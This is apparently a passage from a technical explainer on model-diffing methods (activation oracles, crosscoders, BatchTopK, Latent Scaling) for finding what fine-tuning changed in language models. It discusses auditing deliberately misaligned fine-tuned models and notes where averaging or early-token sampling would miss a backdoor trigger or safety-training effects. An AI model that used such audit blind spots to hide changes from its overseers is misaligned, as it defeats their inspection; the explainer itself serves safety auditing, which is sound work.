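Instead of turning a difference into a list of tokens, researchers can ask a language model to describe it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four chat models to answer questions about the original models' activations. An oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, followed by a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

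h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

For the three open models, the training set had about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. The rest were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation or yes-or-no questions about a text. None of the examples used activation differences or activations from fine-tuned models.

Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless used the oracles to compare models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, each mixed half and half with ordinary chat data. They gave the oracle the activation differences on the first ten tokens of the barista prompt, without averaging over texts, and asked what was happening in "this text". An agent like the one in the ADL study then received ten of the oracle's answers and scored about 2 out of 5 on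 average, the same as with the ADL and slightly better than the black-box agents. The oracle used one fixed question, whereas the ADL needed its steering strength tuned for each model.

They argue that a score of 2 was close to the maximum, since five of the six models showed almost no misalignment outside their subject. But their rubric gave a 3 for naming the subject and hinting that something was off about it. They also report that the models still behaved badly within their subject, so an agent could in principle have noticed that the advice was bad. The difference between "financial advice" and "dangerous financial advice" matters a great deal in a safety audit, and neither method reliably detected it.

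Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles also often give wrong answers with no indication that they might be wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both these errors and answers too vague to be wrong. They changed the training questions, trained on text that the model itself had written, strengthened the added activations and supplied them from five neighbouring layers at once. Together these changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

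Supplying more layers helped most on what Bauer and colleagues call model-diffing tasks. In the closest tasks in their benchmark, the oracle answers questions about a fine-tuned model's activations, such as what the model's taboo word is. The task descriptions don't mention subtracting another model's activations, so it is unclear how much the new oracles would improve on the score of 2. Bauer and colleagues propose training on activations from fine-tuned models as a next step.

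They also found an easy way to filter out guesses, which is to keep only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agree. On the taboo task, this raised accuracy from 47% for single answers to 94%, but left just 19% of the cases.

### What an average hides

Averaging works well for detecting a change that is present everywhere, such as a constant shift towards baking, but poorly for detecting changes that depend on the input. If a backdoor trigger appears in one text out of 10,000 and moves the activation there by 50 units, the average moves by 0.005 units.

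Using only the first few tokens limits the method further. A language model reads from left to right, so the activation at the fifth token depends on at most the first five tokens. Hardly any web pages contain a complete harmful request in their first five tokens, and the sampled text probably contains no chat templates. Yet many of the chat-only features in the Gemma crosscoder study fired mainly on the template's tokens. The ADL could therefore miss most of the effects of safety training even if they were large, so its failure to find a trace in ordinary chat models is weak evidence that the training changed little. Using harmful requests as the texts would help, but averaging over them would still mix refusal with every other change they have in common. A diff-SAE avoids this by learning separate features from the individual differences.

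Averages can also show a difference where training added no new concept. Suppose chat training made every activation 10% longer without changing its direction. In the example above, the earlier model's average activation is (1.5, 2.5, 0.5), so the average difference would be (0.15, 0.25, 0.05). Both vectors point in the same direction, and Patchscope would return the same words for both. The difference's small size would not show up in the result, because Minder, Slocum and colleagues rescale each difference to the typical length of an activation before reading it. The formula for the oracles has the same effect because it divides by ‖v‖. An oracle given this difference would in effect receive the earlier model's average activation, and might describe the prompt as if it were something the model had learned.

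Researchers guard against this mistake by also reading out the earlier model's average activation. In Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope returned many programming words at the first position even before fine-tuning. One of the false facts concerned comments in code, so the grader counted these words as evidence of the fine-tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues noticed the problem because the baseline score was unusually high, and they left that false fact out of their average token scores.

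## How a crosscoder learns features for two models at once

An average difference mixes together everything that training changed. Sparse autoencoders can separate the changes into features, but training a separate one on each model gives two dictionaries of features, with no link between feature 500 in one and feature 500 in the other. Matching the features afterwards is difficult because chance affects which ones an autoencoder learns, so a feature that appears in only one dictionary may not reflect a difference between the models.

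In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. They introduced it mainly to study several layers of one model, where the same concept often persists across layers and separate autoencoders would count it again in each. The method needs almost no change to compare models instead of layers. The researchers described the work as preliminary, comparable to results presented at a lab meeting.

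### From paired activations to shared features

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the base model and the chat model on the same text and record both activations, h_base and h_chat, for each token at the chosen layer. The encoder turns each pair into one list of feature strengths,

f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b),

where E_base, E_chat and b are learned numbers. This is the same as joining the two activations end to end and giving the result to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For Gemma 2 2B, the joined vector has 4,608 numbers.

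The decoder has two directions for every feature, one for each model, and it rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

ĥ_base = f₁d₁,base + f₂d₂,base + … + k_base
ĥ_chat = f₁d₁,chat + f₂d₂,chat + … + k_chat.

The vectors k_base and k_chat are the same for every token, so they can absorb a constant shift between the two models' activations. The crosscoder may then have no feature for that shift, although it would show up in the average difference.

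Suppose a toy crosscoder has two features, with strengths 5 and 2 on some token, and both constant vectors are zero. The direction for "this text is French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both models. The direction for "this is a request to refuse" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the chat model and (0, 0, 0) in the base model. The rebuilt activations are

ĥ_base = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)
ĥ_chat = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5.2, 1.6).

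The entire difference between them, (0, 1.2, 1.6), comes from the refusal feature.

Sharing the strengths makes the two models comparable but limits what the crosscoder can represent. Suppose the base model has a concept of danger that is active on news of explosions, and chat training makes that concept active on requests for instructions too. On those requests the concept is active only in the chat model, and a single shared strength cannot capture this difference. The crosscoder can handle this by adding a second danger feature with no base direction. Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to learn chat-specific features in such cases, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell these features apart from concepts that are new to the chat model.

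A crosscoder can also compare models whose weights can't be subtracted because their architectures differ. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The three models tended to share features in their early and late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the larger two.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

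Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ × Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖),

where the sum runs over all features. The squared terms are the errors in rebuilding the two activations. The last term, known as an L1 penalty, multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. In the toy example it comes to λ × [5 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1)] = 12λ. If the penalty ignored the lengths, the crosscoder could lower it by halving every strength and doubling every direction, which would leave the rebuilt activations unchanged.

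The penalty could instead use the length of a feature's two directions joined into one long vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If a feature's chat direction has length 1, lengthening its base direction from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths but only about 0.005 to the joint length. A small base direction therefore adds almost no penalty under the joint length, and the crosscoder keeps it even if it barely reduces the error. Under the sum, the base direction shrinks to zero unless it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty on its full length.

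*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that adding the lengths separately encourages features that belong to one model, while the joint length produces no such features. But according to Lindsey and colleagues, the joint length gives a better trade-off between the error and the number of active features, so it may be preferable when the goal is not to find model-specific features. Adding the lengths separately can also produce false chat-only features, because it may shrink a base direction to zero even though the base model's activations contain the concept.

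### The relative decoder norm

A direction's length means little by itself, since the crosscoder can trade it off against the feature's strength. But both models use the same strength, so the ratio of the two lengths is meaningful. The relative decoder norm turns this ratio into a score between 0 and 1. Let b be the length of a feature's base direction and c the length of its chat direction. Minder and colleagues divide by the larger length:

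R_max = ½ × [1 + (c − b) / max(b, c)].

Other papers divide by the sum, which gives the chat model's share of the total length:

R_sum = c / (b + c).

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a version of this share that also works for more than two models. Kassem and colleagues use the base model's share instead, so a score of 1 in their paper means that a feature is specific to the base model.

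R_max and R_sum are both 0 if the chat direction has no length, 0.5 if the two directions have equal length, and 1 if the base direction has no length. Otherwise they differ. For example, if b = 0.5 and c = 4, R_max is ½ × (1 + 3.5/4) = 0.94 and R_sum is 4/4.5 = 0.89.

Minder and colleagues sort features into three classes by R_max:

| Class | R_max | Lengths of the two directions | Simplest interpretation |
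|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat direction at most a fifth as long as the base direction | Training removed the concept |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter direction at least four fifths as long as the longer one | Both models have the concept |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base direction at most a fifth as long as the chat direction | Training added the concept |

Features with scores between these ranges belong to no class. The example feature is chat-only under R_max but would belong to no class under R_sum with the same cut-offs, because reaching 0.9 on R_sum requires a base direction no more than a ninth as long as the chat direction. Counts of chat-only features from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula and cut-offs.

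The score also depends on the overall size of the activations. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, and Minder and colleagues found that this pushed the scores of shared features above 0.5. If training only made every activation 10% larger, R_max for a shared feature would rise to about 0.55. A score slightly above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the chat model relies more on that concept.

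### The first result, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Each model had between four and five thousand features specific to it, and most of the rest were shared.

Model-specific features thus made up only about 1% of the dictionary, as one would expect if fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. But this percentage doesn't measure how much of the model changed, because a crosscoder with limited capacity tends to learn shared features, each of which reduces the error in both models. The few model-specific features it learns tend to be active unusually often and hard to interpret.

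Some base-only features represented human-assistant exchanges that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. The base model presumably learned how such assistants talk from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning may have had to replace that idea of an assistant with Claude's.

Lindsey and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features had no immediately clear meaning. They had more success starting from tokens that interested them and checking which features were active there. This method helps a researcher who already has a question about, say, refusals. It is less useful for finding unexpected changes, because the researcher has to know which tokens to look at.

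The two models had about the same number of exclusive features, which is odd because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same symmetry when they compared base and helpful-only versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive features they could interpret were also similar across the two versions, and many fired on chatbot dialogues.

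The researchers tested whether the crosscoder itself causes the symmetry by making artificial activations from a known number of shared and exclusive concepts. The crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, so the method does not force the numbers to match. Removing chat transcripts from the real training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not break the symmetry.

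A further simulation did produce it, using two artificial models that had all the same concepts, some of which were seldom active in both models at once. The crosscoder learned these concepts as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible partial explanation for the real models. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the chat model may have a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. If many of the exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet form such pairs, the crosscoder lists each altered concept twice, once as a concept that training removed and once as a concept that training added.

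### Shared features that point in different directions

A crosscoder treats a feature as shared if it is active on the same tokens in both models, even if its two directions are different. Researchers compare the directions by their cosine similarity,

cos = (d_base · d_chat) / (‖d_base‖ ‖d_chat‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a feature with the base direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the chat direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), it is 0.48. Both directions have length 1, so the relative decoder norm is exactly 0.5 and reveals nothing of this difference.

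In Claude 3 Sonnet, the two directions of almost every shared feature were closely aligned. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that these features represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. But for a few thousand shared features, the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate this closely. Each model had only four to five thousand features of its own, so comparing the models by relative decoder norm alone could miss a substantial part of what training changed.

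Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe such features as "same features, used differently". When they rotated the directions of shared concepts in artificial data, more of the crosscoder's features had low similarity. Rotated concepts can therefore produce the pattern, but something else could have produced it in the real models. There, the low-similarity features often fired on a single token in a specific context, which doesn't seem much like a broad concept such as refusal taking on a new role.

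Since a crosscoder matches features only by when they are active, it could also combine two different concepts that occur on the same tokens. For example, on requests for weapons, the base model might represent the topic while the chat model represents the need to decline. A crosscoder might store both as one shared feature with two unrelated directions. A feature's direction may also rotate without affecting behaviour, because fine-tuning changes the later layers too, and they may have adapted to the new direction. Steering each model with both directions would help distinguish these cases.

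### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeats the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and its crosscoder and code are public. The crosscoder has 16,384 features and was again trained on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens of text. Half of the text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between people and chatbots.

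The three groups appeared again. The vast majority of shared features had closely aligned directions, and a few had very low or negative similarity. Unlike the Claude models, Gemma had far more chat-specific features (about 225, or 1.4% of the dictionary) than base-specific ones (about 60, or 0.4%). Kissane and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from Gemma or from their own training set-up, partly because they didn't know what data Anthropic had used. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues see Gemma's asymmetry as further evidence that the symmetry in the Claude models comes from Anthropic's models or training set-up rather than from crosscoders in general.

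In their replication, Kissane and colleagues also measured how much of the activations the crosscoder captures. With an average of 81 features active, it explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. They then replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones and ran the rest of each model. This preserved 95% of the models' predictive performance, measured against a baseline with the activations at that layer set to zero, which is easy to beat. The prediction loss still rose by 0.45 for the chat model and 0.49 for the base model. Assuming natural logarithms, this corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct next token by more than a third. Some of the differences between the two models may therefore lie in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

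Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns of each conversation with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", because Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model. Their training text therefore contained none of the special marker tokens that were so important in Minder and colleagues' later crosscoder. As a result, their replication probably missed some of the differences between base and chat Gemma.

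They examined only a few exclusive features and chose the most interesting. They think one chat-specific feature fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant responds, and one base-specific feature fires when the assistant begins its response. Both relate to the switch from user to assistant, so they could be two versions of one concept that fire on slightly different tokens, like the pairs in the Anthropic simulation.

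## How the sparsity penalty creates false chat-only features

When Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B, most of its thousands of chat-only features looked like noise. Minder, Dumas and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), an early version of their NeurIPS paper. The penalty can leave a feature with no base direction even when the base model has the concept. They found two ways this can happen, which they called Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature).

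### Complete Shrinkage

Complete Shrinkage happens when the penalty on a base direction outweighs the reduction in error that the direction would bring. Suppose a concept points the same way in both models but has size 1.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. One feature represents it, with strength 1, and the penalty weight λ is also 1. If c and b are the lengths of the feature's chat and base directions, training minimises

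(1 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + (c + b).

The two lengths can be chosen separately. The best length for the chat direction is 0.5, where the slope −2(1 − c) + 1 is zero. The best length for the base direction is 0, because the slope −2(0.4 − b) + 1 is already +0.2 there and any positive length makes the total worse. Lengthening the base direction from 0 to 0.1 cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.09 but adds 0.1 to the penalty. With lengths of 0.5 and 0, the relative decoder norm R_max is 1, so a researcher would label the concept chat-only, even though the base model has it at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

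For a concept of any size s, the same calculation gives a length of s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. In the example, the penalty shortens each direction by 0.5. If the concept had size 0.6 in the base model, its base direction would have length 0.1, a fifth of the chat direction's 0.5, and the feature would still barely qualify as chat-only. Chat training would have made this concept two thirds stronger, which is a much smaller change than adding it.

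The unexplained part of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error, ε_base = h_base − ĥ_base. In the example, this error has size 0.4 along the concept's direction, so a researcher who searched the errors would find the concept there.

### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder does rebuild the concept in both models, but it uses separate features to do so. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models, and appears with strength α. A single shared feature adds

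λα(1 + 1) = 2λα

to the penalty. A split pair, with one base-only and one chat-only feature, adds

λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1) = 2λα.

The shared feature and the split pair reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 crosscoder's loss is no lower when it learns the shared feature. If it learns the split pair, the relative decoder norms would make it look as if training had removed one concept and added another, even though training had changed nothing.

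Splitting the concept has a greater advantage when it is active on overlapping but different sets of tokens in the two models. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, the concept is active in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 30 and only in the base model on 10. The clearest dictionary would have three features, one for each group. A chat-only feature active on 90 tokens and a base-only feature active on 70 could represent the same activations. At strength 1, the penalty is 160λ either way, but the pair leaves room in the dictionary for another concept. The chat-only feature is misleading on 60 of its 90 tokens, because the concept is also active in the base model there.

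### A limit on the number of active features

Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced for ordinary autoencoders in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In a crosscoder, each feature gets a score on each token,

v = f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder keeps the n × k highest scores and sets all other strengths to zero. The older TopK rule kept exactly k features on every token, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average, so some tokens can have more active features than others. After training, the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold, estimated from the lowest scores kept in the training batches, so the features active on one token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

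The score contains the same sum of lengths as the L1 penalty, but it only determines which features stay active. The training loss no longer penalizes length. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths become 1.0 and 0.4, as long as the feature stays active. R_max is then 0.8, which puts the feature in none of the three classes and correctly suggests that the concept is stronger in the chat model.

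BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a split pair takes up two active slots where both models have the concept, while a shared feature takes up one. Over the 100 tokens in the example, the three-feature version fills 100 slots and the split pair fills 160. The extra 60 slots could have gone to other features that reduce the error. But the three-feature version needs one more place in the dictionary, so Minder and colleagues expect the advantage to depend on the dictionary's capacity.

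They also tried scoring features by the joint length of the two directions instead of the sum, but this yielded no more chat-specific features.

### Latent Scaling

A length of zero cannot show whether the base model lacks a concept or the penalty has hidden it. Minder and colleagues therefore developed Latent Scaling, which checks the models' activations directly. It takes a feature's chat direction d and its strengths fᵢ on many tokens, and finds the single multiple β of the feature that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ. The targets can be, for example, the base model's activations on the same tokens. The quantity to minimise is

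Σ ‖βfᵢd − yᵢ‖² = β²‖d‖² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ(d · yᵢ) + Σ ‖yᵢ‖².

This is a parabola in β. Its derivative is zero when

β = Σ fᵢ(d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²).

The formula needs only one pass over the data and no further training of the crosscoder. Computing β once for each model gives the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat,

which should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

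In the shrinkage example, d has length 0.5 and f is 1. The base activation has size 0.4 in the same direction as d, so β_base = (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.8. The chat activation has size 1.0, so β_chat = (0.5 × 1.0) / 0.25 = 2. The ratio β_base / β_chat is 0.4, which equals the concept's strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

If a feature is either off or active at strength 1, and d has length 1, β equals the concept's size in the target times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at 40% strength on all these tokens, or at full strength on 40% of them. Determining whether training strengthened a concept or extended it to new situations requires looking at the individual tokens.

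Latent Scaling also measures only what lies along the chat direction d. If the base model represented the same concept in a direction at right angles to d, the ratio would be 0 and the feature would wrongly appear chat-specific. A different base-model concept that overlaps with d can also raise the ratio of a feature that really is chat-specific.

### Telling the two faults apart

A high ratio on the activations shows that the base model has the concept, but does not explain why the crosscoder failed to give it a base direction. Minder and colleagues find the cause by applying Latent Scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions of the activations, which gives the reconstruction ratio ν^r, and to its reconstruction errors, which gives the error ratio ν^ε.

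After Complete Shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's error. In the example, the base error has size 0.4. The chat error has size 0.5 because the penalty has also halved the chat direction. β is 0.8 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so the ratio of the plain errors is 0.8.

The detailed procedure in the paper's appendix gives a different number because it leaves the feature out of the reconstruction before computing the error. The base error stays the same, since the feature has no base direction, but the chat error grows from 0.5 to 1.0. The chat β becomes 2, and the error ratio falls to 0.4. Leaving the feature out makes sense because a chat-specific feature that the crosscoder reconstructed perfectly would otherwise leave no chat error to divide by.

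After Latent Decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept because the other feature in the split pair adds it. In the 100-token example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the 90 tokens where the chat-only feature is active, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.67.

| Feature | Error ratio ν^ε | Reconstruction ratio ν^r |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only through Complete Shrinkage (first example) | 0.4 | 0 |
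| Chat-only through Latent Decoupling (100-token example, rebuilt without error) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Concept that only the chat model has | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary shared feature | about 1 | about 1 |

The zeros in the reconstruction column are idealised, because on real activations even chat-specific features usually have a reconstruction ratio above zero due to interactions with other features. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A Gemma feature that responds to personal questions passed with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, but a limit of 0.4 would have excluded it.

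### The results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Each had 73,728 features and learned from 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat. They tuned the L1 penalty to leave about 100 features active per token, the same as in the BatchTopK crosscoder, since a difference in sparsity alone could have changed the results. Judged by the relative decoder norm, the two gave very different accounts of chat training:

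| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

They then applied Latent Scaling to the chat-only features, using 50 million tokens. In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 features (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, which they count as a false label. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, one of the 134 features did. Error ratios reached about 0.5 in the L1 crosscoder but were almost all near 0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so BatchTopK had nearly eliminated shrinkage.

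The 67% figure depends on the cut-off. Only 18% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had a reconstruction ratio within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared features. Many of the false chat-only features fall between that range and the ratios expected of true chat-only features, as one would expect if the base model has the concept in a weaker form or on fewer tokens. Calling these features chat-only is wrong, but chat training may still have changed how the model uses them.

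The researchers also found direct evidence of split pairs in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. However, about 60% of the pairs were active mostly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Latent Decoupling doesn't explain these pairs, because a shared feature could not have replaced them. The two models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. A similar search of the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs.

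Minder and colleagues tested whether BatchTopK had a low error rate only because it labelled fewer features as chat-only. They compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK features had both ratios below it. Their appendix lists 301 BatchTopK features against 13 L1 features with both ratios below 0.2, and 979 against 201 below 0.4. But it also lists 3,269 BatchTopK features below 0.8, more than the 3,176 in the comparison, so these counts can't come from the matched sets alone.

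At least 167 of the 301 BatchTopK features below 0.2 were not among the 134 chat-only ones. The usual norm cut-off of 0.9 therefore misses many features that look specific to the chat model when measured directly. Ranking features by relative decoder norm is still informative, since the norm correlated strongly with both the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73).

Ranking features by relative decoder norm was of little use in the L1 crosscoder. One feature, which responds to requests for information beyond the model's knowledge, had low ratios and a clear meaning but ranked 2,598th of 3,176. Another, which responds to questions about Gemma itself, ranked 2,686th. A researcher starting at the top of the list would have gone through thousands of less specific features before reaching either.

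### Other models and another crosscoder

To check whether the fault came from how they had trained their own crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also tested the public L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same layer of the same two models. By Minder and colleagues' measure, it had 265 chat-only features, and 17.7% of these overlapped with the middle 95% of shared features, almost the same share as in the first crosscoder. Its error ratios were even higher, which suggests more shrinkage.

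They then trained four new pairs of crosscoders on other models. Two pairs compared base and chat versions of Llama. The other two compared already post-trained models with versions trained further, one on medical text and the other on reasoning, using reinforcement learning. For these two, the equivalent of a chat-only feature is one that appears only in the further-trained model.

| Models | L1: features labelled as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: features labelled as new | BatchTopK: false |
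|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The Llama results confirm the problem with L1 and show that BatchTopK doesn't remove it completely, since 13 of the 97 features in the larger model were false. The comparison differs slightly from the Gemma one because the researchers had to replace some of Llama's chat template tokens with ordinary ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also had only enough computing power to run Latent Scaling on 10 million tokens.

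Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the medical and reasoning comparisons, but this means little because the crosscoder labelled no features as new. In the medical comparison, Latent Scaling found 13 BatchTopK features with both ratios below 0.2, compared with seven for L1. In the reasoning comparison, it found none for either method. The reinforcement learning may have added no new concepts at this layer, or the crosscoders may have missed them.

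Other researchers have since adopted BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues chose it for Delta-Crosscoder to avoid shrinkage and decoupling, but found that the standard version still misses the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used it with k = 200 on pairs of unrelated models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller DeepSeek model.

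### Whether the features affect behaviour

Latent Scaling shows whether a feature is specific to the chat model, but not whether it makes any difference to what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took activations from the base model and changed only a chosen set S of features to their chat versions:

h_S = h_base + Σ fⱼ(dⱼ,chat − dⱼ,base), summed over the features in S.

For a chat-only feature, this amounts to adding its chat direction. They then replaced the chat model's activation at layer 13 with h_S, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. If the divergence falls, the added features account for some of the difference between the models.

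The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and answers the chat model had written. Without any added features, the divergence was 0.282 over whole answers and 1.047 over the second through tenth tokens. The ordinary base model diverged by 0.482 and 1.69, so using the chat model's later layers had already reduced the divergence by about 40%. The test therefore does not measure changes that training made only in those later layers.

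With both crosscoders, changing every feature to its chat version reduced the remaining divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens. BatchTopK did not capture much more of the difference than L1. Its advantage appeared when the researchers split the 3,176 features from each crosscoder into a top and a bottom half by relative decoder norm:

| Features added | Reduction, first nine tokens | Reduction, whole answer |
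|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, top half | 50% | 18% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 6% | 5% |
| L1, top half | 29% | 15% |
| L1, bottom half | 41% | 14% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, features with a higher relative decoder norm had much more influence on the chat model's predictions. In the L1 crosscoder, high- and low-ranked features had the same influence over whole answers, and the low-ranked features had more at the start of the answer. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well over the first nine tokens as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned useful features, but ranking by relative decoder norm did not identify them. Repeating the L1 test on 700,000 tokens of conversations with other chatbots gave similar results.

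The 50% reduction supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the chat-only features alone produce half of the difference. At most 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half meet the cut-off for chat-only, so most of the group has a substantial base direction. The test also measures predictions averaged over ordinary instructions, so a feature that matters only for refusing dangerous requests could be important and still contribute very little to the reduction.

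Much of the behavioural difference also lies outside the features. To measure this, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and replaced only its error with the chat model's:

h_error = ĥ_base + ε_chat.

Over whole answers, changing the error reduced the divergence slightly more than changing all the features did. Over the first nine tokens, it reduced the divergence by only 45% with BatchTopK and 52% with L1, compared with 78% for the features. The crosscoders therefore capture the start of an answer, where the chat model's approach is set, better than the rest.

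Dumas and colleagues report that both reductions are about 60% over whole answers. These add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive across parts of an activation, so the percentages are not shares of the total difference. But if a crosscoder's error carries as much of the behaviour as its features do, the features give an incomplete list of what changed, even if every chat-specific feature is genuine. Dumas and colleagues found that diff-SAEs left much less of the difference in the error on the same test.

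## Why shared features crowd out the differences

BatchTopK removes the L1 penalty, which shrinks base directions and makes researchers see differences that don't exist. But the crosscoder still has a limited number of features to represent two models. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. Training therefore tends to fill the dictionary with shared features, and the main effect of this limit is to leave out some real differences.

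### Competition for places in the dictionary

Suppose that representing a concept lowers the squared error by 1 in each model that has it, on every token where the concept is active, and adds 0.4 per model to the L1 penalty. A shared feature then improves the loss by 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 on each of those tokens, and a chat-only feature improves it by 0.6. If the dictionary has room for one more feature, a shared concept active on 1% of tokens would improve the average loss by 0.012, and a chat-only concept active on 1.5% of tokens would improve it by 0.009. The crosscoder therefore gets a lower loss by learning the shared concept, even though it is rarer. Learning the chat-only concept would lower the loss more only if it were active on more than 2% of tokens.

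Without the penalty, the two improvements are 2 and 1, which is the same ratio, so BatchTopK does not remove this competition. Dumas and colleagues confirmed this on Gemma 2 2B, where the chat-specific features in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired more often than the shared ones.

A feature can also fire more often by mixing concepts. For example, two chat-only concepts of equal size might each be active on a different 1% of tokens, and their directions might have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A direction halfway between them captures 75% of the squared size of each, so a single mixed feature reduces the error 1.5 times as much as a feature for either concept alone. (If the directions were at right angles, the mixed feature would capture only half of each and reduce the error no more than a feature for one concept.) A researcher reading the texts that activate the mixed feature would find two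 topics with no obvious connection.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations. In one test, there were 700 true features, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder could learn 1,024. The exclusive features it learned fired more often than the shared ones. In another test, with 450 true features and room for 4,096, the two groups fired about equally often. Features therefore competed even when the crosscoder had room for all of them, unless it had a lot of room to spare. Real language models probably have far more features than any crosscoder can learn, so the competition should be stronger there.

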